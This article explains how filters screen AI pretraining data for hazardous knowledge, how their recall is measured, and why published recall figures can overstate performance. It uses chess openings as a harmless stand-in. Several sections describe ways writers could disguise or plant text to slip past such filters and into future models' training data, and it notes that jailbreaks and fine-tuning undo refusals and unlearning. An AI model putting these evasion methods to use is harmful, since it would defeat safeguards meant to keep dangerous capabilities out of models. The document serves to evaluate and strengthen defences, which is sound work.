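# Disguised Hazardous Text and the Filters That Screen AI Training Data

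## How training-data filters work and what recall measures

Developers of large language models first train them on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, puts the text portion at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources. No team of people could read a corpus that large, and some of its text could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon. Many developers therefore run a filter over the corpus before training. "Filter" here means the whole procedure that decides which documents to remove, whether it uses a list of words, a trained model or both.

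Filtering practice varies a good deal, so knowing only that a developer filtered its data tells a reader little. OpenAI reports that it filtered the data for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge and reusing the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by a factor of about two, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists "safety filtering" among the steps it applies to public datasets but gives no detail. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and left detection tailored to individual harms for the future, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

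### What a filtered model should lack

Most safeguards come after pretraining. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, or try to make it forget a subject (unlearning). Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, prompts worded to defeat the model's training, and a few steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can undo unlearning. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, write that Anthropic tried filters because unlearning is weak. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, start from the premise that people can quickly reverse unlearning, while the effect of filtering the corpus resists fine-tuning for longer.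 This difference matters most for models with downloadable weights, because users run them outside the developer's control.

Training-data filters are meant to keep a model from ever acquiring hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about. An argument that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the dangerous capability is called an inability argument.

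Filtering has limits. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that their filtered models could still use the unwanted information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had fetched it. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, but fails for general tendencies such as abusive language. Developers also want a filter against weapons biology to leave ordinary biology alone. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far that is possible, since much of the relevant science can serve both purposes.

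Published experiments mostly test the idea on proxy knowledge, less dangerous knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. O'Brien and colleagues used questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities.

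### A two-stage filter, step by step

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model to know the rules and history of chess but nothing about openings, the named sequences of moves that begin games. The developer might build a two-stage filter modeled on the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

The first stage is a keyword lookup. The developer draws up a blocklist of terms such as "King's Pawn Opening", "Sicilian Defence", "Dutch Defence" and "gambit". O'Brien and colleagues built theirs by having a language model extract technical terms from papers on the unwanted subject, then dropping terms that appeared too often in general biology papers. A program searches every document for the listed terms by plain string matching, which takes almost no compute.

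Any document with fewer than a set number of listed terms (two, in the O'Brien filter) then goes into the corpus with no further check. The rest are escalated, meaning they go to the second stage. Some harmless documents are escalated too. For example, a newspaper report on a minister's gambit over the Dutch defence budget contains two listed terms, "gambit" and "Dutch Defence", if the program ignores capital letters.

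The second stage is a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to score each document, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to concern chess openings. Many documents are too long for the classifier to process at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split them into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored too high. Because the classifier considers the wording as a whole, it should give the newspaper report a low score. More generally, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse such methods, keyword filters more easily remove specific facts, while model-based filters can also remove abstract concepts.

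In the last step, the filter removes every document that scores above a threshold the developer has chosen and returns the others to the corpus. A lower threshold removes more of the chess openings, but also more of the other documents.

Running a lookup before a classifier saves money because the classifier has fewer documents to process. Chen and colleagues found that their best-scoring method, which prompted the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document, cost too much to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier for that. In a two-stage filter, however, the classifier never receives the documents that the lookup doesn't flag, so it can't catch hazardous text that the lookup misses. Developers can avoid this by running a cheap classifier over everything, as Chen and colleagues did. They can also skip the classifier and remove every document that the lookup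 flags, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their stronger variant, which catches more hazardous text than the two-stage filter but also removes more good text.

### Recall, precision and misses

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. Suppose chess openings stand in for the hazardous topic, and a sample contains 100 documents about them. The lookup escalates 90 of these to the classifier, which scores 81 above the threshold for removal, so recall is 81 per cent. The other 19 documents are misses, or false negatives, of which the lookup missed ten and the classifier missed nine.

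The filter's overall recall is the product of the recalls of its two stages, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Improving the classifier cannot raise overall recall above 90 per cent, because the lookup has already let through ten of the 100 hazardous documents.

Suppose the filter also removes 27 documents that have nothing to do with openings. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, so it is 81 out of 108, or 75 per cent. The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.78 here. Rathi and Radford set their threshold where F1 was highest, to balance the two. Balance matters less for an inability argument, because wrongly removing a newspaper report slightly reduces the model's general knowledge, while missing a hazardous document may teach the model what it was not supposed to know. O'Brien and colleagues therefore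 chose to remove too much. Because filtering had little effect on unrelated knowledge, EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is the more common worry.

To calculate any of these figures, a person or another model has to label which documents in the sample are actually about chess openings. Nobody has such labels for trillions of tokens, so recall is always measured on a particular sample.

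### One sentence written four ways

Here is one piece of chess opening theory in four forms. The nicknames are from an imaginary chess club, which calls the King's Pawn Opening "the front door" and the Sicilian Defence "the island". The encoding is ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | Black can meet the King's Pawn Opening with the Sicilian Defence. |
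| Paraphrased | When White starts by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, Black can move the pawn in front of the queen's bishop two squares. |
| In-group nicknames | When they come in by the front door, take them to the island. |
| Encoded | Oynpx pna zrrg gur Xvat'f Cnja Bcravat jvgu gur Fvpvyvna Qrsrapr. |

A whole document in the plain style would have two listed terms in its first line, the classifier would give it a high score, and the filter would remove it.

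The paraphrase contains no listed term, so it passes the lookup and enters the corpus without the classifier checking it. A decent classifier would probably have recognised it from the pawns, the squares and the two colours, so a developer could probably catch it by running the classifier on every document.

Because of the nicknames, the lookup finds nothing, and the classifier would mistake the sentence for one about visitors. Adding "front door" and "island" to the blocklist would escalate thousands of estate agents' listings and pieces of travel writing. The filter has a better chance of catching the document if it also checks the rest of the text, where club members may mention pawns or tournaments, and if the classifier is trained on some of the club's own posts.

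Encoded text also gets past the lookup, and a classifier trained on ordinary prose cannot reliably score it. Encoding may still be the easiest of the four to counter if the developer has thought of it, because a program can undo ROT13 and recover the plain sentence before the lookup runs.

Text like the last three examples is disguised text: its wording hides its subject from a filter, whether or not the writer intended that.

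### Average-case and worst-case recall

Average-case recall is a filter's recall on a sample of hazardous documents as they ordinarily occur. It equals the sum of p × r over all styles, where p is the share of those documents written in a given style and r is the filter's recall on that style. Rare styles therefore have little effect on it.

Worst-case recall is the lowest recall over a stated set of ways of writing the same hazardous content, regardless of how common each way is. Suppose the chess filter removes 95 per cent of plain documents, 40 per cent of paraphrased ones, 5 per cent of those that use club nicknames and none of those encoded in ROT13. Its worst-case recall over plain and paraphrased documents is 40 per cent. Adding nicknames to the set lowers the figure to 5 per cent, and adding ROT13 lowers it to zero, even though the filter is the same.

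A worst-case recall figure is therefore meaningless without the set of styles it covers. An unlimited set would include private ciphers whose key only the writer holds. Every filter scores near zero on those, so the figure couldn't show which filter is better. It would also be a poor measure of danger, since a model can hardly learn from text it has no means of decoding. A useful set contains only styles that someone can write down and test, and from which a model could plausibly still learn.

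When the set is open-ended, as with "any paraphrase an English speaker might write", testers can try only some of its members. The true worst-case recall is therefore at most the lowest recall they find, and a more skilled tester may find a lower one. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about tampering with finished models. Their attacks show that the worst case is at least this bad, and stronger attacks may exist.

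### Where disguised text comes from

Much of the text that filters miss comes from writers who want their readers to understand them and have never thought about filters. The Sicilian Defence, for example, appears in old English chess books as "P-K4, P-QB4", a notation that few players now use, and in German books as "Sizilianische Verteidigung". Anthropic's summary describes training sources in languages from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton, so an English blocklist covers only part of such a corpus. The format of a text can also vary. O'Brien and colleagues had labelled examples that were almost all scientific papers, and they worried that the same knowledge could turn up in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They had a language model rewrite papers in these formats and added the results to the classifier's training examples.

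A filter can also miss a passage because it is short. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional scraps in its English training documents. Similarly, a page of chess opening theory in a long memoir about a marriage might teach a model something. Rathi and Radford propose filtering individual tokens, which keeps the rest of the document.

Other disguised text comes from groups who use coded language among themselves. The members of the imaginary club may enjoy a private joke, or they may be avoiding moderators who delete posts about openings. They want to understand one another without outsiders understanding them, and they don't care whether a language model learns from their posts. If moderators learn what "the island" means, the members will switch to another word, and a blocklist that includes the old one will be out of date. But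 new members have to be able to learn the code, and someone's explanation of it may well be on the web too.

An adaptive writer, by contrast, knows or guesses how a filter works and writes text to pass it. Suppose an enthusiast wants future models to know their openings. The text must get through the filter, but a model must still be able to learn from it, which rules out the heaviest disguises. The enthusiast might produce planted text, which is put on the web so that developers will collect it for training. *Position* warns that people who manipulate public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

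A random, carefully labelled sample of the corpus gives a fair estimate of recall on ordinary variation in wording. For a group's coded language, the sample also has to be recent and the labeller has to know the code. No sample of past documents represents a writer who changes the wording after learning what the filter looks for. Keeping a filter's design secret makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the developer's recall figure. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that developers who reported filtering for safety published neither their methods nor the amount of data they removed.

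## How a high average recall can hide poor recall on disguised text

Average-case recall weights each style of writing by its share of the hazardous documents, so a filter can score well overall while missing most of the disguised text.

Suppose the corpus holds 1,000 documents about chess openings, which again stand in for a hazardous topic. Of these, 950 are in plain language and 50 are disguised. The filter removes 98 per cent of the plain documents and 20 per cent of the disguised ones, so its average-case recall is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% = 94.1%.

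| Kind of text | Documents | Recall | Removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 950 | 98% | 931 | 19 |
| Disguised | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 94.1% | 941 | 59 |

Disguised text makes up 5 per cent of the documents and 68 per cent of the misses. A developer who knows only the overall recall of 94.1 per cent cannot see this, since a filter that caught no disguised text would still score 93.1 per cent. Tuning the filter for overall recall won't help much, because catching the 19 plain documents it still misses would add 1.9 points, the same gain as raising recall on disguised text from 20 to 58 per cent.

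Now suppose the number of disguised documents rises from 50 to 500 while the number of plain ones stays at 950. The same filter removes 931 plain documents and 100 disguised ones, or 1,031 out of 1,450. Overall recall falls to 71.1 per cent, and the number of missed documents rises from 59 to 419.

Lowering the threshold raises recall, but not equally for all documents. Glarou and Jaggi chose a threshold low enough to remove 99 per cent of the medical documents in their test data, with a precision of only 0.45. They did so because the threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15 per cent of those documents in the corpus, and they cite evidence that even a few missed documents affect a model. A lower threshold catches documents that the classifier scored slightly too low, but it does little for those that scored close to zero and nothing for those that the keyword lookup never escalated.

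### The same effect in medical tests

Medicine has good measurements of this effect, because researchers can compare a test with a more reliable one, such as a biopsy. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model with a recall, which doctors call "sensitivity", of 98.1 per cent on X-rays of 643 hip fractures. On the 38 subtle fractures, its recall was 90 per cent. Subtle fractures were therefore 6 per cent of the total but about 4 of the model's 12 or so misses.

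Their result for collapsed lungs is more worrying. The model's overall score was 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and 0.77 on patients without one. Since 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A text classifier may come to rely in the same way on technical vocabulary, which disguised text lacks.

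Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such hidden groups, and a filter's developer could use any of them. An expert can list the groups in advance and label the test data to match, but will leave out any group that didn't come to mind. Someone can read through the errors and look for a pattern, which works only if they recognise it. A program can sort the cases into clusters and compare error rates. Clustering separated the patients with drains from those without fairly well, but it found no useful division in a set of X-rays of arms and legs.

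A test can also perform worse when the mix of cases changes. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smear tests on 1,781 women. The smears detected 93 per cent of the 285 cases among women referred to a clinic, and 70 per cent of the 70 cases among women who came for routine screening. Pooling the two groups gives about 88 per cent, which is wrong for both. Part of the gap arose because the readers knew the patients' histories. When pathologists read the smears blind, the figures were 89 and 75 per cent. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, say that sensitivity typically drops when doctors move a test from a population where the disease is common to one where it is rare. A developer makes a similar move by testing a filter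 on a collection of obviously relevant papers and then running it on the web.

But unfamiliar wording does not always lower recall. *SITO* (2026) reports a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm. Its recall on English was 88.6 per cent overall, ranging from 84.9 to 94.1 per cent across categories of harm. On Ukrainian, and on text that mixed languages, recall was at least as high as on English in every group. In a small check on English, the service did better on text from the kinds of generator that produced most of the test set than on text from a kind held out of it. A developer therefore has to measure recall separately for each kind of text, because it can't be guessed from how strange the text looks.

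### What a test sample can prove

Suppose a developer draws 300 hazardous documents at random and the filter removes all of them. The filter's true miss rate, q, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses in 300 documents is (1 − q)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.01, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses no more than about 1 per cent. When a test finds no misses, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of documents. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

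The limit applies only to the population that the developer sampled. If all 300 documents were plain, the developer still doesn't know how well the filter catches text disguised with nicknames or ciphers. A random sample of 200 hazardous documents from the original example would include about ten disguised ones. Even if the filter removed all ten, its miss rate on disguised text could be as high as 26 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the developer would need 300 disguised documents, or a random sample of about 6,000 hazardous ones.

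Finding enough hazardous documents to estimate recall takes a lot of labelling, because most of the web is harmless. Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search a company's files for evidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the arithmetic. Estimating recall to within 5 points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 385 relevant documents, so if 1 per cent of the files are relevant, someone has to label about 38,500 files. Estimating recall that precisely for a disguised group that makes up 5 per cent of the relevant files would take about 770,000 labels. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most rules for deciding when to stop reviewing lack valid statistical guarantees, which has discouraged their use in some legal contexts.

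Some sampling methods need fewer labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a search for the few paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its conversations with firms. The researchers sorted the paragraphs into ten bands, labelled 60 from each, and weighted the results by the size of each band. This reduced the spread of their recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, around a true value of 0.950. The method is less useful for disguised text, which falls among the harmless documents in the bottom bands. One disguised document in a small sample from a huge band would stand for many others, so the estimate would change greatly depending on whether the sample included it.

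### The bias from labelling only flagged documents

Labelling only the documents that a filter flagged makes its recall look too high, because the hazardous documents it missed are all among the unflagged ones. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Evaluators may make this mistake because hazardous documents are concentrated among the flagged ones.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But if cancer is equally common among the patients who had no biopsy, about 67 of the 100 people with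 abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detected only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent.

This correction works only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. It is also unstable when misses are few. The corrected figure would have been 77 per cent if biopsies had found two cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans, 87 per cent if they had found one, and 100 per cent if they had found none. A developer who finds one or two misses in a small sample of retained documents can expect the same instability.

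The remedy is to draw random samples from both the documents the filter flagged and those it passed, label them, and estimate how many hazardous documents each group holds, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes. Courts sometimes have the parties in a lawsuit do something similar. In a case between O2COOL and Deal Genius, according to the court record on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its searches had not selected and found two that it should have handed over. That rate implies about 490 such documents in the full set, but with only two found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800.

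The numbers are much worse for a pretraining corpus. Suppose the chess filter removes a million documents from a corpus of a billion, and 750,000 of them are about openings. The developer then checks 3,000 of the retained documents and finds none about openings. The true share could still be 0.1 per cent, or about a million documents, so recall could be as low as 43 per cent. To show that recall is at least 95 per cent, the developer would have to check about 76,000 retained documents and find no misses. If the developer of a two-stage filter labels only the documents that reach the classifier, the count leaves out the lookup's misses. In the pretraining corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, 91.58 per cent of documents never reached the classifier.

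Measured recall also depends on who labels the documents. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better than it is. A developer could make the same mistake by having experts read the removed documents and a cheap model read the rest. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the labeller knows the subject but not the club's nicknames, and marks the 40 disguised misses as harmless. The filter then appears to have caught 941 of 960 documents, and measured recall rises from 94.1 to 98 per cent because the labeller and the filter fail on the same documents.

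### Why an adaptive writer breaks the sampling assumption

These calculations all assume that the documents a filter screens later come from the same population as the sample, and that this population doesn't react to the filter. The second assumption fails when writers adapt to the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that methods for tracking gradual change in data don't solve this problem, because they don't allow the change to depend on the classifier.

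Even a writer who doesn't adapt benefits from being able to try more than once. Suppose a filter misses 2 per cent of hazardous documents, and someone publishes 100 of them. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 87 per cent. With 35 documents, that chance is already about 50 per cent. At a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, it is about 10 per cent with 100 documents and 63 per cent with 1,000.

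Real tries are not independent, so 87 per cent can be far too high or far too low. A filter normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the 2 per cent is the chance that a randomly chosen document gets through. Publishing a hundred copies of one document gives the same 2 per cent chance as publishing it once, and lightly edited copies mostly pass or fail together. But a writer who moves to a style that the filter misses 80 per cent of the time needs only two independent tries for a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one document through, and a writer who learns from each failure does better still.

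Developers of training-data filters do have one advantage: someone who puts a page on the web can't easily find out whether a filter removed it from a company's private corpus. A spammer, by contrast, can quickly find out whether a message arrived.

### Filter and writer as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between the person who builds the filter and the person who writes the messages. The writer can change a message that the filter would otherwise catch. Each change has a cost, and getting the message through has a fixed value. The builder gains from classifying messages correctly and loses from each mistake.

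The builder first trains an ordinary filter on unaltered messages. Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, which gives each word points according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds the points and flags a message whose total is above a threshold. The writer then finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total no longer above the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than getting past the filter is worth. Suppose a message is 5 points over, and the available changes would lower it by 3, 3 and 2 points at costs of 6, 9 and 4. The first and third changes together remove 5 points at the lowest cost, 10. A writer who values getting past the filter at 20 will make them, and one who values it at 8 will send the message as it is.

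Finally, the builder responds with a new filter. For each innocent-looking message, the filter identifies the spam messages that the writer would have turned into it and adds their probability to the chance that the message is spam.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated this with 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the spammer's gain from getting a message past the filter at 20, enough to offset adding or replacing 20 words. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed.

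| What the writer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words and pays by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter's recall was 80 per cent before the writer adapted. It fell to zero in the two cases where the writer added words, and to 15 per cent when the writer used synonyms. With the filter that anticipated the writer, recall was again 80 per cent in the cases with added words, but only 66 per cent against synonyms, the closest of these changes to paraphrase.

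These results depend on what the two players know. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each knows all of the other's costs and values, and that the writer knows the filter exactly. They admit that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption. In their version, the writer can only test whether the filter would flag a given message. They prove that against a simple filter like naive Bayes, a writer can use a manageable number of these tests to find a message that passes at no more than twice the lowest possible cost. Outsiders can't run such tests on a training-data filter, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review, found that later improvements on Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model had kept its unrealistic assumptions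 about knowledge.

The assumption helps both players. The 481 misses occur when the writer knows everything about the filter, and a writer who has to guess would do less well. The recovery to 93 misses requires the builder to know which changes the writer can make and what each is worth, and nobody knows this about the people who write on the web. The builder also needs training messages that no adversary has touched, which is hard to guarantee if they come from the web too. Hiding the filter does not solve the problem, since people will still try to get the outcome they want without knowing the rule, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out.

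The costs are also too simple. Dalvi and colleagues add up a cost for each changed word, and later models in the same tradition usually measure cost as the distance between the original and altered features, according to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026). But two sentences can share no words and mean the same thing, and the first few substitutions in a text may do no harm while the last one makes it unreadable. Lowd and Meek allow some changes to cost more than others, so that removing the product's name from an advertisement has a high cost. For someone who wants a model to learn chess openings, the cost is how much less the model learns from the disguised version, and a cost per word is a poor guide to that. Costs can also change in response to the filter. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) starts from cases in which lax oversight lowered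 the cost of gaming, and treats the builder as uncertain about future gaming costs.

Spam filters also have different priorities from training-data filters. Dalvi and colleagues treated losing a legitimate email as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting spam through. At 1,000, the ordinary filter missed 165 unaltered spam messages instead of 94. A developer who wants to argue that a model lacks dangerous knowledge would consider missed hazardous text the worse mistake, so the 80 per cent starting point doesn't predict how a training-data filter would perform. Their model also penalises the filter for each feature of a message it examines, but they couldn't test that part because examining an email takes almost no compute. That part may matter most for a pretraining corpus, where many documents never reach a classifier because of the compute needed to run one.

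Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds in the case where the writer adds words. The filter that anticipated the writer beat the ordinary one in every round, but the two sides kept adapting to each other. Words that the writer added to look innocent became signs of spam, so the writer dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again. The filter's performance kept switching between two levels, so a measurement from one round would have been wrong for the next.

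## How the makers of pretraining filters measured recall

Teams that build pretraining filters have tested them on documents that were easy to label, either scientific papers or text that a language model wrote for the test. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their blocklist caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in such a test. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, reported F1 scores up to 0.96. Neither team measured recall on the corpus it later filtered, and neither tested its filter on text written to evade it.

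### A blocklist drawn from expert-chosen papers

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of hazardous text from WMDP-Bio (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats. Its makers also released two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. One has 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, including the papers behind the questions, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used 15,231 of the proxy papers to build their filter and 2,444 each to tune and test it.

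Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted the terms for the blocklist. The researchers' prompt asked for terms that would be rare or absent outside the scientific literature and excluded words that the Covid-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". The model then judged whether each term, taken on its own, related to biological risk. Finally, the researchers kept only terms for which proxy papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of the occurrences, which left 6,178. These include "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", so plenty of harmless biology contains the two blocklisted terms needed to trigger escalation.

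This procedure collects the vocabulary specialists use with one another. A chess blocklist made the same way, from grandmasters' monographs, would include "Najdorf Variation" but not the words a parent uses to show a child the same moves.

### What the 98 per cent covers

The test set had three kinds of document.

| Kind of test document | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
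| Papers rewritten in other formats | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 6,637 |

The blocklist had 98.02 per cent recall and 58.28 per cent precision on the papers and rewrites alone. With the web pages added, it had 98.21 per cent recall and 44.02 per cent precision.

These percentages imply that the blocklist missed about 194 of the 9,782 hazardous papers and rewrites, and flagged about 6,900 of the 12,884 harmless documents, or 53 per cent. High recall is easier to reach when a list flags half of the harmless documents. Flagging every document in the set would have given a precision of 43 per cent, not far below the blocklist's 58. However, many of the harmless documents were biology papers, which are the hardest to tell apart from the hazardous ones. On the web, the list flagged only 8.42 per cent of pages.

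The main weakness of the test is its narrow range of hazardous documents. Every hazardous document in the smaller test set is, or derives from, a paper in the collection that supplied the blocklist's terms. Sampling error matters less. The rewrites come in threes from the same papers, so the 9,782 documents are equivalent to fewer independent ones, but even 2,444 independent documents would be enough to estimate the miss rate for documents like these to within about half a percentage point.

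### Papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles

O'Brien and colleagues added the rewritten lectures, exams and articles because they saw part of this problem. A Llama model made all three from every proxy paper and from some of the general biology papers. They kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier never trained on a rewrite of a test paper. The rewriting took about half of the computing used for the filter.

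The prompts told the model to act as a professor. The lecture had to include rhetorical questions, real-world examples and hints of changing slides, and the exam had to test technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. But the prompts for the lecture and the article also told the model to keep all technical terminology, which is what a blocklist searches for, so a blocklist could catch those versions as easily as the original paper.

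The 98 per cent figure therefore covers changes of format but not of vocabulary. The test included no paraphrase or in-group nicknames, two of the disguises in the chess example.

Even the published figure for recall across formats is an average. O'Brien and colleagues pooled the original papers with the rewrites, so a reader can't tell what kinds of documents the 194 misses were. If all of them were exams, recall on exams would be about 92 per cent.

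### Web pages that the blocklist had already flagged

The web pages in the larger test set do not solve this problem, although they are real pages in many styles. They came from DCLM, the English-language web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on. The researchers explain in an appendix that Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 DCLM pages that the blocklist had escalated. Because the blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test, it could not miss any of them.

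The published figures fit this exactly. If the blocklist caught the same 9,588 papers and rewrites as before, plus all 1,027 hazardous web pages, it caught 10,615 of 10,809, or 98.21 per cent. The fall in precision also matches what would happen if it flagged all 6,637 harmless web pages. So the rise in recall from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent comes from how the researchers chose the pages, a case of the verification bias described earlier.

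Below the table, O'Brien and colleagues write that the results suggest the filter is probably catching the vast majority of proxy documents. That is a fair reading for biomedical papers, but this test doesn't support it for the web. The web pages were also used to train the classifier, and the choice made sense for that purpose because the classifier only receives pages that the blocklist has flagged.

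The labels show the blocklist's precision on the web. Llama was instructed to count borderline cases as hazardous, and it marked 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged pages, or 11 per cent, as hazardous. If that sample is typical, the blocklist flagged about 34.5 million of the 410 million pages in the main pretraining corpus, and about 3.9 million of those held proxy knowledge. Recall depends on how many of the 375 million unflagged pages also held it.

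| Share of unflagged pages with proxy knowledge | Pages missed | Blocklist's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure how well their filters performed on the real training data, because labelling so much text is hard. But a random sample would have been enough. If they had run the same Llama prompt on another 75,000 pages, this time unflagged ones, and found nothing hazardous, the upper limit on the hazardous share of unflagged pages would have been about 1 in 25,000, and recall would have been above 99 per cent. This estimate would still have covered only the hazardous text that Llama can recognise.

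### A classifier with a threshold of 0.0105

The second stage is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classification, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removes a document if the classifier scores any chunk of it above about 1 per cent.

The researchers set the filter's threshold at 0.0105 because that value removed roughly 5 per cent of the annealing data. Annealing is a final, shorter phase of pretraining on higher-quality text, in this case about 50 billion tokens, with many scientific papers. The threshold therefore reflects how much text the researchers were willing to lose, and they do not tie it to a recall target. A variant with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02 per cent of the annealing documents, compared with 4.96 per cent at 0.0105.

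Their table of filter performance reports results for the blocklist but not for the classifier. The two-stage filter's recall on their own test set is therefore 98 per cent multiplied by the classifier's recall, which is unpublished. The classifier's recall is probably high for papers because the threshold is very low, but this is a guess from the design.

The blocklist also shaped the classifier, because all of the hazardous web pages in its training data contained listed terms. The obvious fix is to drop the blocklist and run the classifier on every page. Going by the compute figures in the paper, classifying the flagged pretraining pages took about 0.2 per cent as much computing as training the model. Classifying all the pretraining pages would take about 2.6 per cent, and probably less, since flagged pages tend to be longer. Most developers could manage that. But the classifier would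 then have to screen hazardous pages without the technical vocabulary, and its training data had few examples of those.

### Judging the filter by what the models know

O'Brien and colleagues also use test scores to argue that recall was high. Their filtered models scored close to chance on questions about proxy knowledge, and they take this as a sign that the filter caught enough of the text containing it.

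To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then ran the annealing phase. Their strong filter used the blocklist alone in both phases. Their weak filter used the blocklist alone in the main phase and the blocklist plus classifier in annealing. They also trained models with the other two combinations.

They scored the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio, because models can often guess multiple-choice answers without knowing the subject. On the full benchmark, always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. The multiple-choice version drops the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The cloze version leaves the options out of the prompt and takes the one to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either version. The last column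 averages four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Main phase | Annealing phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
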